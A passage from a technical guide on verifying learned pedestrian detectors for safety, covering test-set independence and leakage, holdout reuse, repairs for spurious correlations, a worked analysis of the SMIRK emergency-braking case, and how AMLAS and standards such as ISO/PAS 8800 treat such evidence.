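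## Keeping the set independent and retesting after a failure

The sample-size calculations in the last section assume that nobody has adapted the detector to the test images. If the developers have trained on some of those images, or adjusted the detector after seeing its mistakes on them, a perfect score on 299 images no longer shows that the error rate is below 1%. Independence has to cover the source of the images, the people who handle them and the information that reaches the developers.

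An independent source means different visits, streets and pedestrians from those in the development data, and preferably different suppliers. Independent staff means that someone other than the developers collects and labels the images and runs the test. Independent information means that the developers see neither the images nor the results on individual images. A team can have one kind of independence without the others. For example, an outside testing company that buys its images from the developers' supplier has independent staff but not an independent source.

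In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues say that verification should be independent of development in proportion to how critical the model is. Sometimes it may be enough to collect the verification data from different hospitals than the development data. In other cases, the verification engineers should belong to a different team or organisation. On that principle, a colleague who did not work on a detector that counts shoppers could test it, but a detector that brakes a car needs a more independent tester. The next section describes the arrangement in one braking project. In every case, the verifiers must keep a log of how they prevented the verification data from reaching the developers.

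### Why the developers should not see the images

Suppose a detector misses 100 of the 500 pedestrians away from crossings, and the verification team sends those 100 images to the developers. The developers add them to the training data, and the next version finds all 500 pedestrians. The team cannot tell from this score whether the detector learned to recognise people away from crossings or memorised the 100 images.

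Hawkins and colleagues argue for hiding the set mainly because developers could otherwise add any failed example to the training data and find a model that gets it right. That model may still fail on other examples of the same kind.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) shows how large the difference can be. In one experiment, a network was trained to classify a small red square as dark or bright. The brightness of the background matched the label in 98% of the 800 training images, the same proportion as in the crossing example. The network classified all 800 correctly, including the 16 in which the background didn't match. On new images, its accuracy in the worst group was 1.8%, because it had fitted the 16 exceptions individually and still relied on the background for everything else.

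### How independence is lost

Randomly splitting frames is probably the most common cause of leakage between training and held-out sets in video data. If each scene contributes 30 frames and the developers set aside a random fifth of all frames, practically every held-out frame has near-copies in the training data. A detector can then score well by memorising scenes, which is the fault a held-out set should detect. When there is a leak, the detector scores much higher on a split by frame than on a split by scene, and a search for near-identical images across the two sets will usually find the copies. Assigning each drive or visit entirely to one set before extracting frames prevents this leak.

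Shared sites and sensors are harder to notice because the images don't have to look alike. Delzer and Bender also trained a network to find breast cancer in microscope images from two hospitals. One hospital's images were pinker and the other's were more purple. In one version of the data, the hospital matched the diagnosis in 98% of cases. The network scored 99.0% on validation images with the same mix, but 55.3% on images from the same two hospitals in equal groups. A drop at a new site is the usual sign of this problem, although the team still has to count the groups there, as it would for images from a second city.

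A detector may have been trained on images from a public benchmark even if its developers never used that benchmark. Developers often start from a large model that someone else trained on web images, which may include the benchmark's pictures, sometimes with their labels. One sign of this is a clearly higher score on the public images than on new photographs of similar scenes, though the new photographs may simply be harder. It is safer to take new photographs after the large model's training data were collected, keep them unpublished, and avoid labelling services that may keep uploaded images for training.

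Failure reports can leak information about the test set even when developers never see the images. "It misses people away from crossings" describes a whole class of failures, and fixing that fault improves the detector. If the report instead says "It misses the woman in the red coat beside the bus shelter", developers may fix only that one image. When such specific hints have shaped the repair, the new version will improve much more on the old set than on new images of the same kind.

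### What repeated testing does to a pass

Even without any leak, repeated attempts make a pass less convincing. Suppose an unsuitable detector has a probability $\alpha$ of passing by luck. If developers submit $k$ unsuitable versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1-(1-\alpha)^k$$

The table gives this chance for two of the rules from the last section, assuming each version has an error rate of exactly 1% in one group and makes no errors in the others.

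| Unsuitable versions tested | 299 images per group, no errors allowed | 1,000 images per group, four errors allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% |
| 10 | 40% | 25% |
| 20 | 64% | 44% |

Each attempt gives the detector another chance to pass by luck, even if the team uses fresh images every time. The team can allow for this by fixing the number of attempts in advance. To keep the total risk below 5% over five attempts, for example, it could limit the risk at each attempt to 1%, which raises the zero-error requirement from 299 images per group to 459. It should also retest an unchanged detector only if someone has found a fault in the test itself.

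Reusing the same images adds a further risk, because the developers can use each result to shape the next version. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates this with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 hold-out examples, each with 10,000 random features and a label chosen by coin flip. A simulated analyst used the hold-out only to select features, keeping those that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then built a classifier from the 500 strongest. Its accuracy on the hold-out was over 63%, although no classifier could be expected to exceed 50% on new data.

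Their remedy, a method called Thresholdout, limits how much developers can learn from each score on the hold-out. Developers can request a score only through a program that compares it with the training score. If the two are close, the program returns the training score, so the developers learn little more than that the scores agree. If not, it returns the hold-out score with random noise added. It gives only a fixed number of these noisy scores, then stops answering. In the simulation this prevented the false 63%, but the reported accuracy could be off by up to four percentage points, which is too coarse for a safety test that must distinguish an error rate of 1% from one of 0.1%.

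A second method, SparseValidate, suits pass-or-fail tests better. It returns only yes or no and limits how often it may report a problem. Its proof uses a counting argument. If the information released so far could have taken $N$ different forms, the developers could have responded with at most $N$ different next versions, so the risk that an unsuitable one passes is at most $N\alpha$.

In the crossing test, if the team reports only "fail" and stops at the first pass, the developers can have seen only a row of failures before any attempt. $N$ is then 1, and the total risk over $k$ attempts is at most $k\alpha$, just as with fresh images each time. If the team also reveals which of the four groups failed, there are 15 possible reports after the first failure, and the guaranteed limit on the risk for the second attempt rises from 2.9% to 43% under the 1,000-image rule. That is a worst case,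 and real developers would seldom exploit the report so well. But a bare "fail" gives developers little help in repairing a detector, and once the team explains the failure in detail, fresh images are the simplest protection.

### Little overfitting on ImageNet

Repeated use seems to have done less harm in practice than this theory might suggest. Researchers had tuned models on the same ImageNet test images for almost a decade when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected 10,000 new ones for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), following the original procedure as closely as they could. They did the same for CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs, with 2,000 new images. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet images than on the originals, and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images.

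The drop in accuracy on the new images does not seem to come from overfitting to the old ones. If researchers had been fitting the old test set, the latest models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. But each point gained on the old images went with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new ones for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10, and the order of the models hardly changed. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), this pattern held even though the newer models had had more time to adapt to the old test set. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to slightly harder images. They recovered almost the original ImageNet scores by choosing only the easiest of the new candidate images.

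This is good evidence that reuse did little damage to average scores on large test sets. It may not apply to a verification set, where a few images can decide the result. A detector with an error rate of 1.2% will make about 12 errors in a group of 1,000 images. If it memorises eight of the images it gets wrong, it makes four errors and passes. On ImageNet's 50,000 original test images, correcting eight errors raises accuracy by only 0.016 percentage points, which is too small to notice. ImageNet researchers were mostly looking for methods that worked in general, while developers with a failed safety test and a launch date have a reason to repair particular images.

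The replication is also no evidence about shortcuts, because new images collected by the original procedure probably contain most of the same coincidences.

### Finding the cause of a failure

When a detector fails, the verification team should first find out why, using its own images and keeping them from the developers. As the two-by-two test showed, a detector that relies partly on stripes can miss the same share of pedestrians away from crossings as one that overlooks half-hidden people. The team can tell these faults apart by testing the detector on matched pairs of images, with and without removable stripes, and analysing the results as in the last section. If the detector's answers are the same with and without the stripes, the team should look at other causes, including wrong labels.

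Sometimes the team needs more images to identify what went wrong. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a network that predicts stopping distances and behaves safely at every tested combination of temperature, humidity and rain except three. The verifiers would gather more data around those three points to find the exact conditions that cause the failure.

The cause of a failure also determines which part of the work to reopen. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) suggests analysing the conditions of a failure to decide whether to change the robustness requirements and then collect more data. For example, if the requirement covered only pedestrians at crossings, retraining to the same requirement could reproduce the fault.

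### Repairs

The most direct repair is to train on more varied data. The developers photograph people away from crossings and crossings without people, until stripes no longer help to predict the label. They must find or stage these scenes themselves, at different sites from the verification team's. Editing existing images is cheaper but can introduce the traces described earlier.

If new images are hard to get, developers can make the rare groups count for more. The simplest way is to show the network images from each group equally often. Kumar did this on Waterbirds and raised accuracy on the worst group from 57.3% to 85.8%, while accuracy on landbirds over land fell from 99.7% to 96.8%. With groups inferred from the blurring test instead of true labels, the worst group reached 80.8%. These figures come from a single training run. A related method, Group DRO, aims to minimise the loss of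 the worst group instead of the average:

$$\min_f \; \max_g \; L_g(f)$$

Here $L_g(f)$ is the average loss of system $f$ on group $g$. During training, the method gives more weight to groups whose loss has been high. The method can fail if a large network memorises the few images in a rare group, so developers have to regularise the network or stop training early.

Retraining only the last layer is quicker. A network's earlier layers turn an image into features, and the last layer weighs them to produce the answer. If the earlier layers have learned to detect human bodies as well as stripes, new weights in the last layer may be enough to fix the problem. Developers compute these weights from a small set of images with groups of equal size, preferably images the network has not seen. The repair cannot work if the earlier layers never learned to detect bodies.

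Delzer and Bender compared these methods on small data sets that resemble a hard practical case. Most of the sets had 800 training images and eight examples in each rare group. They also tested a method that alters images so that the network's answer changes. A judge decides whether the true label has changed too, and the method adds the image to the training data if it has not. The table gives accuracy on the worst group of the test data.

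| Task and coincidence | No repair | Last layer retrained | Group DRO | Altered images added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square, background | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Smiling, strength of a watermark | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 51.2% |
| Blond hair, gender | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 52.1% |
| Cancer, hospital (two rare groups) | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 45.9% |
| Cancer, hospital (one rare group) | 42.1% | 60.5% | 75.6% | 36.2% |
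| Stage of an ovarian follicle, its size | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

No repair came near the 95% worst-group accuracy used as an example in the last section, and three of the 18 results are worse than no repair. Adding altered images did best overall, but Bender helped to develop that method. In these tests, its judge was also a second network trained on balanced data, which the other methods did not have. Last-layer retraining was at a disadvantage because the researchers reused training images that the networks had mostly memorised, to keep the comparison fair. The results are therefore a better guide to how hard repair is with eight examples per group than to which method is best.

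The developers can also leave the detector unchanged and narrow the operating domain, for example to the factory site mentioned earlier. They then need to retest on fresh images from the narrower domain, because if they drew its boundary around the groups that happened to pass, they would be selecting favourable results.

### When one repair strengthens another shortcut

A repair may reduce reliance on one spurious correlation and increase reliance on another. *MiMu* (2025) describes networks trained on images in which the background, a watermark or both predicted the label. The networks trained with both cues relied less on the background than those trained with the background cue alone, which suggests that removing the watermark cue could increase reliance on the background.

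*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) gives figures for UrbanCars, a benchmark in which both the background and a second object usually match the kind of car. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy falls when the background, the second object, or both conflict with the label. Sebra is a repair method that uses no labels for either feature.

| Conflicting feature | Ordinary training | After repair with Sebra |
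|---|---|---|
| Background | 8.3 | 3.8 |
| Second object | 10.1 | 14.8 |
| Both | 61.4 | 23.2 |

The repair more than halved the effect of the background, but the effect of the second object grew. That increase is uncertain because the figure of 14.8 has a margin of 8.0 over three training runs. The paper's own method, given a hand-made list of shortcuts, avoided this trade-off and reduced all three drops to 2.1 points or less.

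The last row matters for test design regardless of the repair's effect. After ordinary training, the two conflicts caused drops of 8.3 and 10.1 points separately but 61.4 points together. A verification set that breaks only one coincidence at a time would miss most of this weakness. For the pedestrian detector, the team should include some wheelchair users away from crossings, as well as wheelchair users at crossings and upright people away from them.

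### Choosing between repaired versions

Most repairs have settings to choose, so developers end up with many versions and need data to pick one. In all but one of Delzer and Bender's data sets, the validation data held only two images from each rare group, so a version could score only 0%, 50% or 100% on such a group. A poor version that is right 60% of the time gets both images right 36% of the time, so about seven out of 20 such versions will have a perfect score on the group. A good version that is right 90% of the time will miss at least one image 19% of the time.

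The consequences were clearest for a method that removes the coincidental feature from the network's activations at one chosen layer. For one version of the hair-colour data, removing gender at the first layer scored best on the validation images, but removing it at the sixth scored best on the large test set. The researchers followed the validation score, and average accuracy over the four groups rose only from 76.2% to 77.1%. For the coloured squares, validation and test data agreed on the best layer. Two images can apparently represent "dark square on a bright background" fairly well, but not the variety of men with blond hair.

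Having more images in the rare groups did not fully solve the problem. For the ovarian follicles, the selection method still favored a version with 76.6% average group accuracy over a nearly identical one with 81.1%. Wrong group labels made the selection less reliable. When software supplied the group labels for the smiling faces, the version with the best validation score did poorly on the test, while the one ranked twelfth did about as well as the best version found with correct labels.

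Developers therefore need a separate selection set, built like the verification set but from different images and sites. With 200 images per group instead of two, a version with 80% accuracy in a group would outscore one with 90% well under 1% of the time. Without a selection set, developers will be tempted to submit every version for verification and choose between them by the results, which would make the verification set part of development.

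### Retesting on fresh images

The retest should cover every group, not only the one that failed, because the repaired detector is a new model. Once the team has fresh verification images, it can give the old ones to the developers for training or for checking that a known fault has not returned, but a score on the old images should no longer count as verification.

Collecting new images for every retest is expensive, because under the 1,000-image rule four groups need 4,000 independent scenes for each attempt. A team that expects failures can collect enough for two or three tests at the start and keep the later sets hidden until they are needed. It should divide the sets by site, so that a detector adapted to the streets in the first set gains no advantage on the second. All the sets will share any mistake in the design, however. If the team learns from the first test that every empty crossing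 was photographed at dawn, it has to correct the later sets as well.

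## A worked case: verifying a pedestrian detector for emergency braking

SMIRK is an emergency-braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. A Swedish group from research and industry built it so that others could study a complete safety case for a learned component. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes its requirements, test design and results. The research institute RISE hosts the code under an open licence and warns users never to run it in a real vehicle. The detector is a small network with about 7.5 million parameters, and its scores don't show what detectors can do today. The case is still useful because the team followed AMLAS from beginning to end and published enough counts for an outsider to recheck the conclusion.

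### From two hazards to numerical limits

A simulated radar tracks whatever is in front of the car. If the car would hit an object within four seconds, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to the detector, which looks for a pedestrian. If the detector finds one, a second network, the filter, checks whether the object resembles the training images. Hand-written rules then exclude impossible cases, such as flying pedestrians. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes at full power.

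The team identified two hazards. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the person may die, but the driver can still brake. If SMIRK brakes for nothing, which the team calls ghost braking, this can also be fatal, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. This difference may explain why the team limited false alarms much more strictly than misses. The detector must identify 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres, miss at most 7% within 50 metres, and produce at most one false positive per 1,000 images within 80 metres. The 80-metre range fits the four-second rule, since a car at SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h covers 78 metres in four seconds.

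The numbers do not follow from the hazards. The 93% comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance, and an earlier study inspired the limits on misses and false positives. Borg and colleagues checked by experiment that 93% was workable, but no calculation links the 7% miss rate to an acceptable number of crashes, unlike in the lane-keeping case described earlier. They also require the detector to identify pedestrians whatever their size or appearance, but set no separate limit for each kind of pedestrian.

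### New figures on the same road

The simulator's catalogue has eight human figures and five plain shapes, which the team divided among three bodies of data:

| Data | Human figures | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business casual, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes, child, male road worker | Cube, pyramid |

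Each human figure went through the same 616 scenarios. In most, the figure crossed the road from the left or right, at one of four speeds, seven angles and ten distances. In the rest, it walked or ran along the road. Each shape crossed the road in 20 scenarios. The simulator recorded ten images a second and supplied exact labels.

Using different figures for development and verification was a good decision, because a detector that had memorised the three development figures would probably fail on new ones. But the 208,884 verification images come from only 1,848 scenes with a pedestrian and 40 with a shape, and they show just three people.

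Semcon led the development of the detector, and engineers from Infotiv led the verification. The Infotiv engineers had no part in building the model, although both companies belonged to the same research project. The images did not come from independent sources, because the team generated all three datasets in one simulator.

### How the test counts a detection

The detector draws a box around each pedestrian it finds. The test compares this with the true box by a measure called intersection over union:

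$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{\text{area inside both boxes}}{\text{area inside at least one box}}$$

A value of 1 means that the boxes match exactly, and 0 means that they do not overlap. Borg and colleagues count a detection as correct if the value is at least 0.5 and as a false positive if it is lower. If the detector's box covers only the upper 45% of the true box, the value is 0.45 and the detection counts as a false positive, even though braking would be correct. In one of their examples, a reasonable detection scored 0.3 because the true box had been stretched, probably by a single stray pixel of the person.

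The team defines a miss as an image with a pedestrian in which the detector draws no box, but the published counts don't match this definition. Correct detections and misses add up to 202,712, the number of images with a pedestrian, so the test must have counted each badly placed box on a pedestrian as both a miss and a false positive.

### The verdict and two discrepancies

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With the filter |
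|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections per image, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses per image, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% or 3% (see below) | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The system also met its limits on position error (12.8 cm at worst, with 50 cm allowed) and processing time. Infotiv concluded from its verification that SMIRK met every requirement, but it met the false-positive requirement only with the filter switched on.

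The first row understates how well the detector did. Its percentages are out of all images, including those without a pedestrian, so a perfect detector would score only 96.3%. Of the pedestrians within 80 metres, the detector alone found 99.9%, and the system with the filter found 98.0%.

The limit in the last row is uncertain. The written requirement is that 99% of five-image sequences contain no more than one miss, which allows 1% to contain more, but the results table allows 3%. Borg and colleagues kept the 99% in the journal version and again counted 2.3% as a pass. Under the requirements as written, neither version of the system passes, because the detector alone produces too many false positives and the detector with the filter has too many repeated misses. The mismatch may be a slip that went unnoticed because the internal test result, 0.24%, satisfies both limits.

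Repeated misses were also more common than chance would produce. If the misses had fallen at random among the pedestrian images, only about 0.4% of sequences would have contained two or more. The misses evidently clustered in particular scenes, which suggests a persistent cause.

A second discrepancy is that the number of misses with the filter appears as both 2,927 and 2,972. The counts of correct detections show that 2,927 pedestrians were missed within 50 metres and 2,972 within 80 metres, and that one table wrongly gives 2,972 for both. The error is harmless because either number gives a miss rate of 3.2% within 50 metres.

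### The road worker

The filter is an autoencoder, which compresses and rebuilds each image. It learned from the training images, so it should rebuild familiar objects well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the rebuilt picture of a detected object differs too much from the original, SMIRK does not brake. It then ignores that object for the rest of the scene, so wrongly rejecting a pedestrian even once can lead to a collision.

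The table shows how many images of each new figure the system missed, at all distances. Each figure is visible in roughly 67,600 images.

| Figure | Test | Missed by the detector alone | Missed with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in casual clothes | Internal | 91 | 102 |
| Man in business casual | Internal | 99 | 109 |
| Woman in business clothes | Verification | 74 | 87 |
| Child | Verification | 4,126 | 4,329 |
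| Road worker | Verification | 54 | 2,600 |

All but about 300 of the detector's failures to detect the child occurred at more than 80 metres, where a child fills only a few pixels and the limits do not apply, so the total makes the problem look worse than it is.

The road worker is a more serious problem. Borg and colleagues report his results under "male pedestrians", a group of 69,292 images in which he is the only figure. He accounts for 2,546 of the 2,762 correct detections that the filter threw away, all of them within 50 metres. Subtracting the other two figures' misses from the total in that range leaves at least 2,591 misses for him. Since all three figures went through the same scenarios, he should appear in about a third of the images in that range, or 30,900. His miss rate is therefore about 8.4%, which is above the 7% limit, although the average of 3.2% is below it. SMIRK would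 have failed if the team had applied the limit to each group separately. The team examined the children separately, as the most troublesome group, and found a miss rate of only 0.81% within 50 metres.

The detector itself recognised the road worker almost perfectly, so the fault lies in the filter. The most likely explanation is that the filter learned to use casual or office clothes as a cue for pedestrians, because every person in the development data wore them. The other three new adults also wore such clothes, and the filter added only 10 to 13 misses for each of them, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain the road worker's result. His sex is an unlikely cause, since two of the three development figures were men.

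One figure is not enough to confirm this, because the road worker may also differ from the others in build or equipment. If the simulator allowed it, the team could put the worker in a suit and the businesswoman in work clothes, then rerun the same scenes. If the rejections followed the clothes to the other figure, clothing would be the cause.

The internal test did not reveal the problem. With the filter on, it measured a miss rate of 0.31% within 50 metres, a tenth of the verification result. The separate verification figures exposed the problem, as intended, but the pass criterion used an average that hid it.

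### Pyramids mistaken for people

The false-positive rate hides a similar problem. The detector alone produced 990 false positives over all distances, 534 of them on images from scenes with the three human figures. The other 456 must come from the scenes with shapes, which supplied only 1,000 images. On those images alone, the false-positive rate is about 46%. The overall rate per image looks small because 97% of the verification images contain a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues mention pyramids but not cubes among the causes of the false positives.

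Cylinders appeared in only 0.23% of the development images, so the rule "any object is a pedestrian" would have been right 99.8% of the time. The team found that including the cylinders was essential for teaching the detector to tell people from shapes, but the distinction evidently did not carry over well to pyramids, or to the cones in the internal test. The developers had also chosen the detector's cut-off to give 0.1% false positives per image on their validation data, in which the cylinder was the only shape.

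With the filter on, SMIRK rejected every shape. All five shapes are grey, according to *SMIRK and MoreSMIRK datasets*, the description by AI Sweden, which hosts the data. The filter may have rejected them for their colour or their plain surfaces, in which case an orange traffic cone could still trigger the brakes and a person in a grey raincoat might not. The cube and pyramid in the verification data are grey like the cylinder in the development data, so they cannot show whether this happened.

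### People at the edge of the picture

The system also did poorly on pedestrians who were only partly in view. The team defined this group as people whose ground-truth box touches the edge of the image, which gave 1,031 images. The detector alone found 84.0% of these pedestrians, but only 78.1% with the filter.

This could mean that the detector relies on seeing a complete human outline. There are other possible explanations: an arm at the edge of a picture is harder for any system to recognise, and the overlap measure penalises small boxes heavily. Up to 22 of the 165 misses in this group were boxes with too little overlap. To separate these explanations, the team could take images of fully visible people whom the detector finds, crop them, and record how much of the body has to remain for the detector to find them.

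The detector also missed exactly 165 pedestrians within 50 metres, and these misses are probably from the same images. If so, it missed nobody in that range who was fully in view, which suggests the scenes were very easy. The road is empty, so nobody was half hidden by a hedge or a parked van.

### From 2,430 combinations to 25 scenarios

Tests on single images cannot show whether the car stops in time, so Borg and colleagues also ran the whole system in the simulator. They varied six conditions: three starting positions for the pedestrian, three distances, six human figures, three walking speeds, five directions and three car speeds. This gives 2,430 combinations. They used a program to choose 25 scenarios, and they report that these scenarios include every pair of conditions at least once.

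That cannot be right for all pairs. Six figures and five directions make 30 pairs, and each scenario contains only one of them. The published list lacks nine of the 30. For example, the road worker never walks straight towards the car or straight away from it, although the businesswoman runs straight towards it in one scenario. A reviewer can check this in a minute by multiplying the lengths of the two longest lists of conditions.

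SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. The car slowed from 11 to about 3 metres per second in one case and hardly at all in the other. In the 13 scenarios with a shape, SMIRK never braked for it. The team then repeated every scenario with random changes of up to 10% in the numerical settings and again recorded a pass each time.

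These runs provide little evidence about whether the filter would reject the road worker, who appears in four of the 25 scenarios, or eight runs counting repeats. If the filter had an 8% chance of rejecting him in each run, all eight would still succeed about half the time.

### What the empty road could not test

Every image shows a straight country road through open land, in clear weather and without other traffic. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that hardly anything except the clouds varies between scenes, and that only scripted objects appear. A detector cannot predict the label from the background alone, because the background is the same with and without a pedestrian. But it could learn to respond to anything that stands out against an empty field, and the false alarms on pyramids suggest that this detector partly did. New human figures on the same road stand out just as clearly, so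 the high detection rate is not evidence against this explanation.

A test for it would need more groups:

| In the road | Open field behind | Hedge, fence or wall behind |
|---|---|---|
| Person in office or casual clothes | In the set | Add |
| Person in other clothes | Road worker only | Add |
| Grey shape | In the set | Add |
| Coloured object, such as a traffic cone or post | Add | Add |
| Nothing | In the set | Add |

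A detector that relies on contrast with the field should miss more people in front of a hedge. It should also raise false alarms on coloured objects, and perhaps on the fence itself. The simulator could produce matched pairs by sending the same figure along the same path in front of both backgrounds. The new groups would also need many different people and objects.

Some of these groups lie outside SMIRK's operating domain, which allows only open green fields and at most one pedestrian. The team can leave out hedges and walls for now, but would need them before widening the domain to ordinary country roads. Clothing is worth adding now because the requirements already rule out any dependence on appearance. The coloured objects also seem worth adding, since the team used the plain shapes to stand for things that could appear on the road.

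*PCICF* (2025) later extended the data with MoreSMIRK, a set of 104 simulated sequences in which several pedestrians cross at once. The sequences vary the number of people, their grouping and the side they come from, so they would help test a detector on crowds but would not supply the missing groups for clothing, colour and background.

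## From a passed test to a safety claim

The SMIRK team used its test results as one piece of evidence in a safety case. Such results show only how a detector performed on the test images. A claim that a car is safe also covers streets and people that aren't in those images, so the safety case needs an argument that the results carry over to them. AMLAS provides a template for this argument.

### The verification argument in AMLAS

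AMLAS presents the argument as a diagram, with the main claim at the top, supporting claims beneath it and evidence at the bottom. The table applies the testing part of the template to the pedestrian detector, using Paterson and colleagues' version.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The detector meets the safety requirement | The four claims below |
| The test results meet the requirement | At most four errors in 1,000 scenes in each group |
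| The data are sufficient to verify the intent of the requirement in the operating context | The list of coincidental features, scene counts for each group, annotation checks, and results for a deliberately faulty detector |
| The test platform is sufficiently similar to the one in use | The same camera, image processing and chip as in the car |
| Verification was independent of development | A log of who collected, stored and saw the images |

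The team repeats the argument for every safety requirement. It accepts the requirements as set in earlier stages of AMLAS, including any that cover only pedestrians at crossings.

The claim about the data needs the most judgement. According to Paterson and colleagues, verification data need not be balanced or complete, because they should over-represent difficult but realistic cases. The data must still include pedestrians away from crossings, because the claim includes the word "intent", and a requirement to detect pedestrians is meant to protect all of them.

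AMLAS also allows formal verification, a mathematical proof about the model, instead of or alongside testing. Many of these proofs show that the model's output stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a tiny amount. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a user learns little from such proofs about how the model will behave in rain. They would not rule out reliance on stripes either, because removing a crossing changes many pixels by a large amount.

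### Where an undiscovered coincidence breaks the argument

Suppose the developers and the verification team both took their photographs in summer, and every pedestrian's legs are visible in them. The detector has learned to look for a pair of legs, so it would miss someone in an ankle-length coat. The test results are correct, the test used the right hardware, and the developers never saw the test images. Only the claim that the test data are sufficient is false, and nobody could discover this from a score on this test set.

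Bayes' rule shows how much a pass is worth in this case. Suppose that before the test the team thinks there is a 90% chance that the detector is sound, with an error rate of 0.1% in one group, and a 10% chance that it is faulty, with an error rate of 1%. Under the 1,000-image rule, the sound detector passes that group 99.6% of the time and the faulty one 2.9% of the time. After a pass,

$$P(\text{sound}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{0.9\times0.996}{0.9\times0.996+0.1\times0.029}\approx 0.997$$

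But if the fault is that the detector relies on visible legs, the faulty detector passes this test as often as the sound one. Replacing 0.029 with 0.996 gives 0.9, so the pass gives the team no more reason to believe the detector is sound.

One partial safeguard is to have several teams work out the data requirements separately, as the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) recommends. It treats good agreement between the teams as an important sign that the requirements are valid. For lists of coincidental features, the overlap can also give a rough estimate of how many features both teams missed. Ecologists count animals in a similar way. If one team lists $a$ features, the other lists $b$, and $m$ appear on both lists, the estimated total is

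$$\frac{a\,b}{m}$$

If one team lists 12 features, the other lists 10, and eight appear on both lists, the formula estimates 15 features in total, of which the teams have found 14. If only four appear on both lists, the estimate is 30, of which they have found 18. The formula assumes that the teams think independently and that all features are equally easy to think of. In practice both teams will list the obvious features, and they could both miss another, such as winter coats, even if their lists match exactly. The true number missed is therefore probably higher than the estimate.

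### What standards and official guidance ask for

The National Academies find that learned components need testing to ensure that they have not learned spurious correlations, and suggest altering backgrounds and other irrelevant parts of the input. They say that test data and explanation tools must improve before this works well, and identify a research gap in practical ways to prevent or detect such learning. Their report is advisory, so compliance is voluntary.

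For road vehicles, the main document on AI is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, whose first edition ISO published in December 2024. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which needs less consensus than a full international standard. It applies to safety-related electrical and electronic systems that use AI in series-production vehicles other than mopeds.

Abbaspour and colleagues list nine properties that ISO/PAS 8800 sets out for safety data: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. None is specifically about spurious correlations, but several are relevant to them. Completeness, for example, includes coverage of safety-critical scenarios, which should include pedestrians away from crossings. Independence helps less, because data from separate sources can still contain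 the same spurious correlation.

*Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) describes ISO/PAS 8800 as a supplement to two older standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers systems that cause harm without malfunctioning because their design is inadequate for the situation. A detector that depends on stripes fits that description, so the standard implies checking for shortcuts.

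UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products (third edition, 2023), is more general. According to the National Academies, it requires developers to support every safety claim with evidence and reasoning. An assessor can therefore ask why the test data are sufficient, but this rule does not require the team to look for shortcuts.

Thomas and Conrad report that ED-324/ARP6983, the planned aviation process standard for products with AI, was due at the end of 2024 and had not appeared by January 2025. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has published its own guidance in a concept paper, whose second issue came out in March 2024. In it, the agency asks applicants to evaluate a trained model on a test set separate from the training and validation data.

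In October 2021, regulators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom issued ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. Under these principles, test data should be independent of the training data, with attention to shared patients, equipment and sites, and testers should consider "potential confounding factors". A chest drain in an X-ray could be such a factor, so this wording comes close to a description of spurious correlations.

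### How well public driving datasets document independence

Abbaspour and colleagues also reviewed the publications behind well-known driving datasets and tools for evidence of each of the nine properties, and rated that evidence as explicit, partial or absent. The table gives their ratings for the four datasets of real driving.

| Property | KITTI | nuScenes | Waymo Open | DAIR-V2X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
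| Correctness, integrity, traceability, verifiability | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit |
| Accuracy, completeness, representativeness | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Temporality (allowance for ageing data) | Absent | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Independence | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Independence is the weakest of the nine, with no explicit evidence for any of the four. The review covers publications rather than images, so "absent" means that the makers did not document independence, and the training and test images might still be separate. However, the only entry in the review with explicit evidence of independence, a separate study, found that the training, validation and test data in nuScenes and another collection, Argoverse 2, often cover the same places. When the researchers separated the places, road-mapping methods performed significantly worse.

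These collections were meant for comparing methods, not for approving a car. Before using one for verification, a team would have to check it for overlap with its own development data and then count the groups.

### Whether testing can support very low failure rates

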